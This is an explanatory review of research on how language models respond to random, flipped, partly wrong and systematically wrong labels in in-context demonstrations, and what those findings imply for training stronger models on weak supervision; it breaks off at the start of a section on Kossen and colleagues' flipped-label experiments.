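# How language models treat wrong labels in demonstrations, and what that implies for weak supervision

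## Demonstrations, labels and the ways labels can be wrong

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, do not change. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, along with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They typically gave the model as many examples as fit in its input, between 10 and 100. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one from its training. Much of the later research on wrong labels grew out of that question.

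Each example, or demonstration, pairs an input with a label. Here is a short prompt for sorting film reviews:

```
A warm and funny film. -> positive
Dull from the first scene to the last. -> negative
Great, another sequel nobody asked for. -> negative
The cast is superb. -> positive
I left the cinema smiling. -> positive
A wonderful cure for insomnia. -> negative
A great way to ruin a Saturday. ->
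```

The last line is the query, and a capable model continues it with "negative". The prompt doesn't state the task, so the model has to infer from six lines what kind of text this is, what the possible answers are and where the answer goes. Researchers still use prompts this simple. For example, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) used a dozen such lines to trace how a model gets from demonstrations to an answer.

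### One prompt, five sets of labels

The labels above are gold labels, the ones that count as correct. To find out how much a model depends on them, an experimenter changes only the words after the arrows and leaves the reviews and their order the same.

| Review | Gold | Random (one draw) | Flipped | Partly wrong | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film. | positive | negative | negative | positive | positive |
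| Dull from the first scene to the last. | negative | negative | positive | positive | negative |
| Great, another sequel nobody asked for. | negative | positive | positive | negative | positive |
| The cast is superb. | positive | positive | negative | negative | positive |
| I left the cinema smiling. | positive | negative | negative | positive | positive |
| A wonderful cure for insomnia. | negative | negative | positive | negative | positive |

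In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) made random labels by drawing each one uniformly from the allowed set, so the labels carried no information about the inputs. In a short prompt, many random labels can still be right by chance. About a third of the possible draws for these six reviews put the right label on four or more of them, so the result from a single draw is weak evidence.

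Flipped labels swap the two classes, so every positive review is labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive". All six labels are wrong, but they carry as much information as the gold labels because anyone who knew about the swap could undo it.

In the partly wrong column, two of the six labels are wrong, and the errors follow no pattern in the reviews. Min and colleagues describe such prompts by their percentage of correct labels. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) uses this percentage to measure a model's sensitivity to label errors. It fits a straight line, $y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$, to the model's accuracy $y$ at several percentages $s$ of correct labels, and takes the slope $\beta_1$ as the sensitivity.

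The last column also contains two errors, but these come from an imaginary supervisor who takes praise literally and so misreads sarcasm. These errors are systematic, meaning that they follow a pattern in the input and a learner can predict them. A model that has learned this pattern will label the query, "A great way to ruin a Saturday", as positive, whereas the two scattered errors in the partly wrong column don't favor any particular label for it.

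The terms for such errors predate in-context learning. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes them with a table of probabilities, where $T_{ij}$ is the chance that an input of true class $i$ is given label $j$. Under symmetric noise at rate $\tau$, with $c$ classes, an input keeps its correct label with probability $1-\tau$ and gets each wrong label with probability $\tau/(c-1)$. Labels are uniformly random when $\tau = (c-1)/c$. For two classes this is one half, so flipping half the labels at random leaves no information about the true class. At $\tau = 1$ every two-class label is flipped, and the labels again fully determine the true class. Information falls quickly as labels go from gold to random. If the two classes are balanced, a label that is wrong one time in three carries about 0.08 bits, compared with one bit for a gold label.

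In the survey, label noise is "instance-dependent" when its probability depends on the input's features as well as its class. Systematic errors are noise of this kind. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes instance-dependent noise as better suited to modelling real annotation errors. This is plausible, since annotators tend to mislabel hard or misleading cases rather than making mistakes at random.

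Two other manipulations are common. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023, cited in later papers as Wei et al.) replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar". These labels are arbitrary rather than wrong, and a model can score above chance with them only by learning the pairing from the prompt. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave every demonstration the same label, which was far more damaging than random labelling, at least in the models tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters.

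### The prior, fine-tuning and weak supervision

A model may answer the query correctly because of the demonstrations, or because it could already tell praise from complaint. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. A base model has had only this phase, while an instruction-tuned model has had further training on tasks written as instructions. Wei and Zhou (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, a short account of the Google study, give the example of a question about the sentiment of "This movie is great", with the answer "Positive". Instruction tuning always uses labels in their ordinary sense, so it may strengthen a model's tendency to use them that way. Base and instruction-tuned models therefore need separate treatment whenever the labels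 are wrong.

A model's prior is the answer it would give from pretraining alone. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) call it the "pre-training preference" in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. Researchers usually measure it by asking the model for an answer with no demonstrations, though the details differ. Min and colleagues take the most probable of the allowed labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gives the model a one-sentence instruction, lets it write a few tokens and discards any answer that matches no label. On one set of film reviews, this removed 12% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers, so the measured prior covers only the reviews where the model's answer matched a label.

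The prior can also be wrong. Without demonstrations, the same Llama model was right about 90% of the time on film reviews, but only 41% of the time, worse than a coin toss, when it had to say whether two questions meant the same thing. Experimenters like sentiment tasks because models have good priors on them. But when the prior and the truth nearly coincide, experimenters can't tell from a correct answer which of the two the model was tracking.

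Wrong labels can also reach a model through fine-tuning, which continues its training on labelled examples and changes its weights. Brown and colleagues say that fine-tuning typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. The effect of misleading training data remains in the weights, whereas a misleading prompt affects only the answers that follow it.

Weak supervision is training on unreliable labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studies the form most relevant here. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on gold labels, had it label examples it had not seen, and trained a much larger model on those weak labels. The small model stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and the experiment measures how far the larger model can outperform the small one. Burns and colleagues stress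 that the errors in their weak labels are instance-dependent and much harder to deal with than uniform noise. In the film-review example, they are more like the mistakes of a supervisor who misses sarcasm than like labels chosen by coin flip.

### Reading accuracy under wrong labels

In the standard experiment, researchers corrupt the labels in the demonstrations, leave the test set alone and score the model's answers against the correct labels. Suppose a model scores 90% on a two-class task when the labels in its prompt are correct. If the experimenter flips every label in the prompt and the model ignores them, it still scores 90%. If it follows them perfectly, it scores 10%, because it reverses all its answers and only the ones it used to get wrong are now right. In this setting, a very low score is a sign that the model has learned well from the prompt.

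Many results fall in between. Let $a$ be the accuracy with gold labels, and let the model apply the flipped rule to a share $q$ of the test inputs, easy and hard alike. Its expected accuracy is then

$$(1-q)\,a + q\,(1-a) = a - q\,(2a-1).$$

With $a = 0.9$, a score of 50% corresponds to $q = 0.5$. But a confused model that guessed every time would also score 50%, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Lu and colleagues therefore say that a model has switched to the flipped rule only if it scores significantly below guessing. The GPT-3 models did not meet this standard because their scores fell to about 50% and stayed there. The study used 100 test inputs per dataset, so a score near 50% on any one dataset has a standard error of about five points.

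When half the labels are flipped at random, a model that ignores the labels still keeps its 90% accuracy, while one that relies on them entirely drops to 50% on average because they carry no information. A drop in accuracy under random labels therefore shows that the model was using them. It can't show that the model would adopt a wrong rule, because random labels contain no rule. Testing that requires flipping all the labels or introducing systematic errors.

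Studies also score answers against different keys, which makes their results easy to confuse. Lu and colleagues keep the true labels for scoring, while Kossen and colleagues flip the key along with the demonstrations, so a model that follows the flipped rule 90% of the time scores 10% in the first study and 90% in the second. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) scores against the true labels when the demonstration labels are random and against the flipped labels when they are flipped. Kossen and colleagues also record the probability that the model assigns to each answer. This probability can fall sharply without changing the model's answer, and accuracy doesn't measure that drop.

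When a task has only two classes, every wrong answer matches the flipped label, but with three or more a wrong answer may not match the label shown in the demonstrations. Krishna Kumar tested one three-class task, deciding whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another, with each label replaced by the next in a cycle. The Llama model gave the true answer 59% of the time and the answer that fitted the shifted labels 27% of the time. The remaining 14% matched neither. Accuracy alone would not have shown how the 41% of wrong answers were divided.

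Krishna Kumar's central measure, the "semantic override rate", is the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. Because flipping changes every label, no answer can match both, and the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the reversed rule perfectly. The zero rate for all eight models therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that small models cannot take on a reversed rule. The share of answers that match the flipped labels is more informative, and it was about half on the two sentiment datasets.

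Averages can also hide an effect. Liu scores only the test items whose true label is missing from the prompt, and on one task none of the six models got more than 12% of them right. A model that repeats the only label in the prompt gets the remaining items right automatically, so an average over both groups would have been near 50% and looked like guessing.

### Copying and correcting

In papers on flipped labels, a model "overrides" its prior when it follows the prompt instead of what it learned in pretraining. Applied to supervision, the same word suggests the reverse, that the model rejects its supervisor's mistake. Burns and colleagues avoid this clash by writing that the student "imitates" the supervisor or disagrees with it. In this report, a model in either setting "copies" when it answers as the wrong labels suggest and "corrects" when it gives the true answer despite them. In the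 example above, the model at 10% copies and the model at 90% corrects.

"Copying" and "correcting" describe a model's answers, not how it reached them. A model that ignored the labels counts as correcting, and so does one that detected the error. A model can correct a label only if it can produce the right answer, and if its prior is wrong, falling back on it replaces the supervisor's error with the model's own. Copying is sometimes the desired behavior. Someone who deliberately redefines "positive" for a special purpose wants the model to follow the new definition, and Kossen and colleagues, who score against the flipped labels, count this as success. But a redefinition and a mistake can look identical in the prompt.

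It is hard to predict whether a more capable model will copy a fallible supervisor more or less. Lu and colleagues note that larger models presumably have stronger priors, which should make them harder to mislead, but a larger model may also be quicker to spot the pattern in a set of wrong labels. Burns and colleagues describe the same tension for fine-tuning. A strong model might learn to imitate its supervisor, errors included, because it is trained to match the supervisor's labels. Or the weak labels might only draw out something the model already knows. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, summarize the existing theory as holding that the student inherits the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. A more capable student can presumably represent more of both the truth and the error.

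## The 2022 finding that random labels do little harm, and its correction

Random labels are useless in ordinary supervised training, but they seemed to do little harm in prompts. Min and colleagues found that most of their models scored almost as well with random labels in the demonstrations as with gold labels. Three months later, another group reported large drops in score with one of the same models on many of the same datasets.

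### The random-label experiment

Min and colleagues tested six language models: GPT-2 Large and MetaICL (774 million parameters each), GPT-J (6 billion), two fairseq models (6.7 and 13 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion). MetaICL is GPT-2 Large trained further on many datasets formatted as demonstrations.

Each model answered in two ways. In the direct method, the model is given the review, and its answer is the allowed label most likely to come next. In the channel method, the label comes before the review in every pair, and the answer is the label that makes the review most probable. Six models and two methods give 12 set-ups, which the paper counts as 12 models.

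Of the 26 datasets, 16 were classification tasks such as detecting sentiment, paraphrase or hate speech. The other 10 were multiple-choice tasks, where each question has its own options. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations, and Min and colleagues repeated each test with five different draws of demonstrations. Because of limited resources, they tested GPT-3 and the larger fairseq model on only six datasets, with three draws. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice tasks and macro-F1 on classification tasks. Macro-F1 averages a score for each class, so a model scores poorly if it always names the most common one.

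Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly every set-up. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and MetaICL's scores fell by less than one point. When Min and colleagues drew the random labels in proportion to the true class frequencies, the drop shrank, from 5.0 to 3.5 points for GPT-J with the channel method.

They then made every label wrong in nine of the datasets. MetaICL kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice, while GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification but still scored significantly higher with 16 wrongly labelled demonstrations than with none. A model that had learned from the labels in these demonstrations would have reversed its answers on a two-class task.

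A footnote in the paper weakens the classification result. Under the direct method, GPT-2, GPT-J and the smaller fairseq model were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets. If a model is guessing even with gold labels, random labels can lower its accuracy by almost nothing, so including these cases brings the average drop in accuracy closer to zero.

### Four things a demonstration conveys

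If correct labels contribute so little, something else must explain why demonstrations help. Min and colleagues considered four things that a demonstration conveys: the set of possible labels (the "label space"), the kind of text that serves as input, the format of an input followed by a label, and the mapping from inputs to their correct labels. To separate them, they built prompts that kept some and removed others. Applied to the film reviews, the variants look like this:

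| Variant | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | A warm and funny film. -> positive | all four |
| Random labels | A warm and funny film. -> negative | format, label set, input text |
| Unrelated text, random labels | The council will repair the bridge in March. -> negative | format, label set |
| Random English words as labels | A warm and funny film. -> ladder | format, input text |
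| Inputs only | A warm and funny film. | input text |
| Labels only | positive | label set |

Replacing the demonstrations' inputs with sentences from news articles lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups tested. Scores hardly changed in the fourth, direct MetaICL. On multiple-choice questions, direct GPT-J did worse with the unrelated sentences than with no demonstrations.

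The effect of the label set depended on the method. Under the direct method, replacing random labels from the task's label set with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. Under the channel method, the difference was at most 2 points, and the random words sometimes scored higher. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because a channel model receives the labels as input and doesn't have to generate them.

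The 2022 study also tested whether the format of input-label pairs matters. Demonstrations with only inputs or only labels were about as good as no demonstrations, or worse. But under the channel method, the same inputs followed by random words preserved 75% to 87% of the gain from gold demonstrations. With direct MetaICL, unrelated sentences paired with random labels preserved 95% of the gain in classification. Pairing each input with a label, even a meaningless one, evidently mattered a good deal.

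Min and colleagues wrote that if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels from the prompt, their findings suggest that language models don't learn new tasks at test time. On this view, the model already associates a positive review with the word "positive", and the demonstrations help it use that association. Min and colleagues allowed for a broader sense of learning that includes adapting to the format and the label set. They also drew the testable implication that in-context learning may fail on a task whose input-label relation the model has not picked up in pretraining.

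### Large losses behind a small average

The most direct reply was *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, which Kang Min Yoo, Junyeob Kim and colleagues first posted in May 2022. They objected that an average over many datasets hides how much the datasets differ, and that Min and colleagues had generalized from a narrow range of settings. They tested 17 classification datasets, mainly with GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and preferred the direct method, with accuracy as the metric.

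Their first measure, label-correctness sensitivity, is the slope $\beta_1$ defined earlier. Across the 17 datasets it was about 0.3, so each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. At that rate, a prompt with every label wrong would score about 30 points lower than one with every label right. On individual datasets the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

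A slope does not show how the damage compares with the benefit of having demonstrations in the first place. For that, Yoo and colleagues defined the Ground-truth Label Effect Ratio (GLER):

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{gold}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{gold}} - y_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $y$ is the model's score with gold labels, with random labels or with no demonstrations. Suppose a model scores 80 with gold labels, 70 with random labels and 50 with no demonstrations. Gold demonstrations add 30 points, and switching to random labels loses 10 of them, so the ratio is 10/30, or one third. The other two thirds of the gain don't depend on the labels being right. Yoo and colleagues set any ratio below 0 to 0 and any ratio above 1 to 1.

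The appendix gives GPT-J's accuracy on each dataset. The slopes and ratios below are calculated from those figures. Where clipping changed a ratio, the original value is in brackets.

| Task | No demonstrations | All wrong | Random | Gold | Slope | GLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 75 | 49 | 54 | 90 | 0.38 | 1 (2.5) |
| Financial news | 30 | 18 | 20 | 71 | 0.55 | 1 (1.2) |
| Question types | 22 | 18 | 28 | 49 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
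| Hate speech | 89 | 14 | 64 | 80 | 0.72 | 0 (−1.8) |
| Medical question pairs | 50 | 45 | 50 | 51 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

On the medical pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, GPT-J performed at chance even with gold labels, so random labels could not lower its score. On film reviews, random labels lowered its score by 37 points. Averaging the two results would give a moderate effect that neither dataset shows. Across all their datasets, Yoo and colleagues likewise found that the model could barely do the task where the slope was below 0.1.

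Their most striking example was hate speech. They report a gap of up to 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels with GPT-J, although the appendix shows 67. Either figure is poor evidence that the model learned from the pairing of posts and labels. About nine in ten test posts are not hateful, and without demonstrations GPT-J's accuracy and macro-F1 match those of a model that always gives the most common answer. Making every label wrong fills the prompt with labels that are rare in the test set. A model that merely repeats them will be wrong about nine times in ten, even if it has not related the labels to the posts.

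Yoo and colleagues recognized this problem and repeated the test on the imbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt. The average slope was lower but still substantial, at 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. The film reviews are a cleaner test because their two classes are nearly equal in size. Even there, when all the labels in the prompt were wrong, GPT-J had an accuracy of 49% and a macro-F1 of 34%, which means it gave nearly every review the same answer rather than learning the reversed rule.

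The GLER is informative only when gold demonstrations clearly help. On the hate-speech dataset, GPT-J did worse with gold demonstrations than with none, so the denominator is negative and the clipped ratio is zero, even though this dataset has the steepest slope. On the medical pairs, the ratio of 0.40 comes from differences of about one point, which could easily be chance.

GPT-J's average loss in the appendix is large, so averaging over datasets can't fully explain the disagreement. Random labels lower its accuracy by about 19 points over 16 datasets (the published row for the seventeenth duplicates another). In macro-F1, the measure that Min and colleagues used, the loss is about 13 points. It is still about 10 on the 14 datasets common to both papers, compared with at most 5 in nearly all of the original set-ups. This comparison uses the same model, method and score. That leaves details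 such as how the prompt separates its parts, how the data were prepared and whether scores are adjusted for label length. A result that changes this much with such details is hard to state as a general fact about in-context learning.

The channel method reduced sensitivity to the demonstrations' labels, as did a fuller task description in the prompt and calibration, which corrects for a model's general preference for some answers over others. Adding demonstrations, from 1 up to 16, increased sensitivity. Min and colleagues had used the channel method for their headline chart and for the follow-up tests on classification, so their most prominent results came from the method that is less sensitive to labels.

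Yoo and colleagues also replaced the labels with arbitrary letters or numbers while keeping the pairing between inputs and labels intact. The models did better with these than with real label words paired at random, so they must have been learning something from the pairing.

### Falling confidence and longer prompts

Kossen and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment in 2023 on newer models from the LLaMA and Falcon families, and revised their paper in 2024. They drew the random labels from those in the training set, which keeps the classes in their usual proportions. They also measured performance with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that fit in the model's input. This took little compute because a language model predicts every token of its input from the ones before it. In a prompt with 50 demonstrations, the model's prediction for the tenth label is the same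 one it would make if given only the first nine as demonstrations. They averaged the results for each model and task over 500 random sets of demonstrations.

Their main measure was the log likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. On film reviews, random labels lowered it by 0.51 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. In natural logarithms, that is a 40% fall in the typical probability of the correct label, for example from 0.90 to 0.54. In a two-class task, 0.54 is still enough for the right answer.

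The Falcon models' probabilities on film reviews also worsened and their uncertainty grew, but only the 40-billion-parameter model lost much accuracy. Accuracy fell more often in the LLaMA families, in some cases to the level of guessing. The harm grew with the number of demonstrations, which makes sense if the model is learning from the labels, because more random labels are stronger evidence that the answers are unrelated to the inputs.

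The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 did worse with random labels than with gold labels on all nine tasks, and its log likelihood fell by 0.04 to 0.80. Smaller models often showed little difference on tasks that compare two sentences, but many of them could hardly do those tasks even with gold labels. When demonstrations with gold labels beat guessing, random labels almost always made the predictions significantly worse.

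Kossen and colleagues suggest four reasons why Min and colleagues' 2022 experiment found so little harm from random labels. Min and colleagues did not look at probabilities, and they used only 16 demonstrations, although the harm increases with more. Only one of their models, GPT-3, had over 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more to random labels. Some of their models may also have done little better than guessing on some tasks.

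The explanation that the models were guessing has the most support. Min and colleagues confirm it for three set-ups in a footnote, and Yoo and colleagues found low sensitivity to labels on exactly the tasks their models could not do. Coarse metrics also contribute, but they can't explain everything, because GPT-J's accuracy clearly fell on film reviews and financial news.

Min and colleagues tried between 4 and 32 demonstrations and found a steady gap of about one point between correct and random labels, except in classification with four demonstrations, where the gap was 4.4 points. But for classification they used MetaICL, whose performance had barely changed with random labels in the main experiment, so it was unlikely to show the harm growing with more demonstrations.

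Model size is the weakest of the four explanations. GPT-J has only 6 billion parameters, and Yoo and colleagues found that sensitivity rose with size up to about that size, then levelled off. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reran the experiment on all 16 of the original classification datasets, using seven newer models with only about a billion parameters each. Their performance varied significantly with the share of correct labels, contrary to the 2022 result. When at least three quarters of the labels were wrong, adding demonstrations made the models worse. These newer models were more sensitive to labels than the much larger ones Min and colleagues tested, so better training may matter as much as scale.

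Kossen and colleagues also tested the suggestion that models can't learn an unfamiliar relation from a prompt. They asked each model to identify who wrote each message in a private exchange between two of the paper's authors. The messages had never been public, so no model could have learned these two people's styles in pretraining. All but one of the models did better than chance. This result and their experiments on flipped labels rule out the strict reading of the 2022 finding, that models learn nothing from how inputs are paired with labels.

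### What random labels can still convey

The original finding that random labels show a model what kind of task it has and which answers are possible has held up better. Sometimes this information is most of what the model needs. Kossen and colleagues saw this in the smaller Falcon models, whose predictions on film reviews occasionally improved with more randomly labelled demonstrations. They attribute the improvement to the models recognizing the task without learning it from the labels.

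*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) reports an extreme case with ChatGPT. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, gold demonstrations raised its accuracy by 30.6 points over no demonstrations, and demonstrations with only wrong labels raised it by 29.4. On a paraphrase task, wrong labels did slightly better than gold ones. Wrong labels were also almost as good as gold ones at getting models to answer with an allowed label in the expected form, which probably accounts for much of these large gains. Labels mattered more where demonstrations helped less. On film reviews, gold demonstrations raised GPT-3's accuracy by 5.6 points, while wrong ones lowered it by 5.0. Wrong labels also turned the Mistral model's small gains on several datasets into losses.

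Models that take audio input show the same division. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels in its demonstrations so that each audio clip carried another clip's label. Both models tested still answered in the required format as often as before and recognized speakers' emotions about as well, but their transcription became noticeably worse. This is probably because emotion labels come from a short list, which the model can read off the prompt even when the labels are attached to the wrong clips. A transcript fits only one clip, so a mismatched one demonstrates the wrong behavior.

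Liu shows how much depends on which labels appear in the demonstrations. In a task with four possible animals, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters identified dogs 90% of the time when all four labels appeared, but only 46% of the time when "dog" was missing. In a separate test with two animals, when Liu labelled the demonstrations with a mixture of five nonsense words, four models gave the correct word a probability of less than 0.2%. Random labels also did harm, but the amount varied between models. When the four animal labels were random, a Llama model with a billion parameters fell only from 78% to 73%, while a Pythia model of the same size fell from 78% to 46%.

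Min and colleagues suggested that someone with no labelled data could pair unlabelled inputs with random labels and get nearly the benefit of correctly labelled demonstrations. Researchers returned to this idea in 2026 as a way to elicit knowledge from a stronger model. How well it works depends on the model and the task. On film reviews, randomly labelled demonstrations raised GPT-NeoX's accuracy from 75% without demonstrations to 85%, close to its 88% with gold labels. The same procedure lowered GPT-J's accuracy from 75% to 54%.

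## Flipped labels and model size

Flipped labels test whether a model will follow a wrong rule, which random labels can't do because they contain no rule. In 2023, Jerry Wei, Yifeng Lu and colleagues found that flipped labels misled the largest models most easily, despite those models' strong priors.

### The flipping test

"Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently" tested five families of models. Three came from OpenAI: GPT-3, InstructGPT, which has further training in following instructions, and Codex, which has further training on computer code. The other two came from Google: PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM at each of those sizes.

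The seven tasks covered sentiment in film reviews, sentiment in financial news, hate speech, whether a sentence is subjective or objective, duplicate questions, entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and question type. The flipping test used only the other six tasks and left out question type, which has six classes and so no single way to flip its labels.

Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations per class, or 32 for a two-class task, which is twice as many as Min and colleagues used. The researchers flipped a growing share of the labels, drew new demonstrations for every test input, and scored the answers against the true labels on 100 inputs per dataset.

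The model that most clearly followed flipped labels was text-davinci-002, presumably the largest InstructGPT model. Its average accuracy was 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with every label flipped. If it had followed the flipped rule on every test input, its accuracy would have been 9.7%. The formula given earlier for mixed behavior implies that it followed the flipped rule on about 84% of them. The accuracy of small models barely changed, and often stayed above 50% even when every label in the prompt was wrong. The accuracy of the GPT-3 models fell to chance level but no lower.

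Lu and colleagues conclude that the ability to follow labels that contradict the prior appears only with scale, but how much of this comes from size alone is less certain. OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so the study assumes that their names reflect their order of size. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the middle PaLM model, yet the paper counts it as "small" because it behaves like the small ones. Even with correct labels, this GPT-3 model was only guessing on two of the tasks, so it could not have followed flipped labels on them either. The largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored above 80% on both tasks with correct labels.

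The PaLM family gives cleaner evidence because its models share the same training data and procedure and differ only in size. Flipped labels also affected the larger PaLM models more, with accuracy as low as 31% when all labels were flipped. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024), a theoretical paper, reports the same trend in both base and chat models from a similar experiment with 1,000 test prompts per dataset and five runs.

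The one exception was the task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where accuracy dropped in every model family and at every size. Lu and colleagues could not explain why. Perhaps the models' prior about what counts as "subjective" is weak, which would make it easier for wrong labels to override.

### When a minority of the labels is wrong

A real supervisor rarely gets everything backwards, so the range from about 10% to 40% flipped is closer to practice than the end of the curve. Suppose again that a model scores 90% with correct labels. It might ignore the labels in the prompt, adopt whichever rule most of them support, or follow the two rules in proportion to how often each appears. The expected accuracies would be:

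| Labels flipped | Ignores the labels | Adopts the majority rule | Matches the proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 25% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| 40% | 90% | 90% | 58% |
| 75% | 90% | 10% | 30% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

The last two models agree at both ends of the range but differ by up to 32 points in the rows between 10% and 40%. A model that follows fully flipped labels perfectly could therefore be almost unaffected by a supervisor who errs at random a quarter of the time. Lu and colleagues chart the whole range but give figures only for its two ends, which aren't enough to distinguish the two kinds of learner.

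Other experiments suggest something in between. Yoo and colleagues measured an average slope of about 0.3. If the decline is steady, a model would lose 3 points with 10% of the labels wrong and 12 points with 40% wrong. The model in the table would lose 0.8 points for each percentage point of wrong labels if it matched the proportions. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, five of the seven models, all with around a billion parameters, still improved with more demonstrations when a quarter of the labels were wrong, so the correct labels evidently helped them more than the wrong ones hurt.

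The decline isn't always steady, though. Liu varied how many of eight demonstrations were labeled "cat" and tested the models on descriptions of dogs. A Qwen base model with 8 billion parameters got 42% of them right when seven demonstrations were labeled "cat", and none when all eight were.

These figures all concern errors scattered at random, not systematic ones.

### Labels with no meaning of their own

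A model can fail to follow flipped labels either because it can't learn a rule from the prompt or because it can but still answers from its prior. Lu and colleagues distinguished these cases by replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that the labels' ordinary meanings could not influence the model's answers.

Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when the labels were replaced with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". On entailment, the two smaller PaLM models scored around chance, and only the 540-billion-parameter model did clearly better. The two smaller Codex models scored around chance on entailment and hate speech, while the largest scored above 80%. Numbers, letters and names of fruit worked about as well as "foo" and "bar" for the largest Codex model.

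The most informative comparison involves text-curie-001, a mid-sized InstructGPT model. On film reviews it scored 94% when the labels were "foo" and "bar", so it could learn a rule from the prompt. It followed flipped labels 74 points less often because of its prior knowledge of what those labels mean. The smallest models often did no better than guessing with either kind of label, while the largest did fairly well with both.

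As models grow, they therefore seem to gain first the ability to learn a rule from examples, and then the ability to apply it when it contradicts the usual meaning of the words. Mid-sized models have the first ability but little of the second. If a supervisor reversed every label, such a model would still give the correct labels, but because of its prior rather than because it had detected a mistake.

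The link with size is less clear on a numerical task. Lu and colleagues labelled lists of random integers by whether a weighted sum of each list's numbers was above or below a hidden threshold, and the model had to classify a new list. With 16 numbers per list, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points and the smaller ones by at most 9. Among the PaLM models, size made little difference. The researchers infer that something besides size must explain the Codex result.

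### Instruction tuning strengthens the prior

Lu and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, and concluded that instruction tuning improves learning from examples but strengthens the use of the prior even more. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM model scored 9.6 points higher than the PaLM model of the same size and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model. When the labels were flipped, Flan-PaLM followed the examples less than PaLM did. Even with every label wrong, no Flan-PaLM model's accuracy fell below guessing, while PaLM's fell to 31%.

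This can't be true of instruction tuning in general, because text-davinci-002, which readily copied the labels, was also trained to follow instructions. Lu and colleagues did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they could not tell what else differed between the two model families.

A newer pair of models shows a similar pattern to PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Krishna Kumar tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with eight flipped demonstrations. On two sets of film reviews and one of hate speech, the base model's accuracy fell to 37%, 41% and 35%, while the instruction-tuned model's stayed at 47%, 48% and 54%. The base model also scored lower on duplicate questions, but higher on another paraphrase task.

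The format of the prompt matters too. When Liu gave every demonstration the same label in a plain-text prompt, instruction-tuned models lost between 52 and 87 points. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost only 18 when the prompt used the chat format from its training. Liu adds that the benefit of the chat format varies between model families.

### Symbol tuning restores copying

Instruction tuning may weaken a model's ability to follow flipped labels because its labels always have their ordinary meaning. If so, training with meaningless labels should restore the ability. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*. They fine-tuned Flan-PaLM models on prompts from 22 datasets, removing the instructions and replacing each label with an arbitrary symbol from a set of about 30,000. The models could solve these tasks only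 by inferring each symbol's meaning from the demonstrations.

They then tested the models on tasks not seen in training, with the labels flipped in both the demonstrations and the answer key. A high score therefore means that a model followed the flipped labels. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by about 34 points for the 62- and 540-billion-parameter models. The training had included no flipped labels, so the models had learned in general to take a label's meaning from the prompt.

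The gains from symbol tuning are large mainly because Flan-PaLM started far below the level of random guessing, meaning it mostly gave the true answers. Symbol tuning raised the average only to about that level. On three datasets, however, including the one on subjective sentences, the tuned models followed the flipped rule clearly more often than not.

On ordinary tasks with meaningful labels, symbol tuning lowered the smallest model's score by 6 to 7 points and raised the larger models' scores by up to 4. Wei and colleagues suggest that the small model may have overwritten some of its prior knowledge. Symbol tuning helps users who redefine a label on purpose, but it also removes a safeguard against labels that are wrong by mistake.

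### Flips that stop short

Kossen and colleagues ran flipped-label experiments on the LLaMA and Falcon families and concluded that demonstrations can't fully overcome a model's prior. This seems to contradict the Google conclusion.

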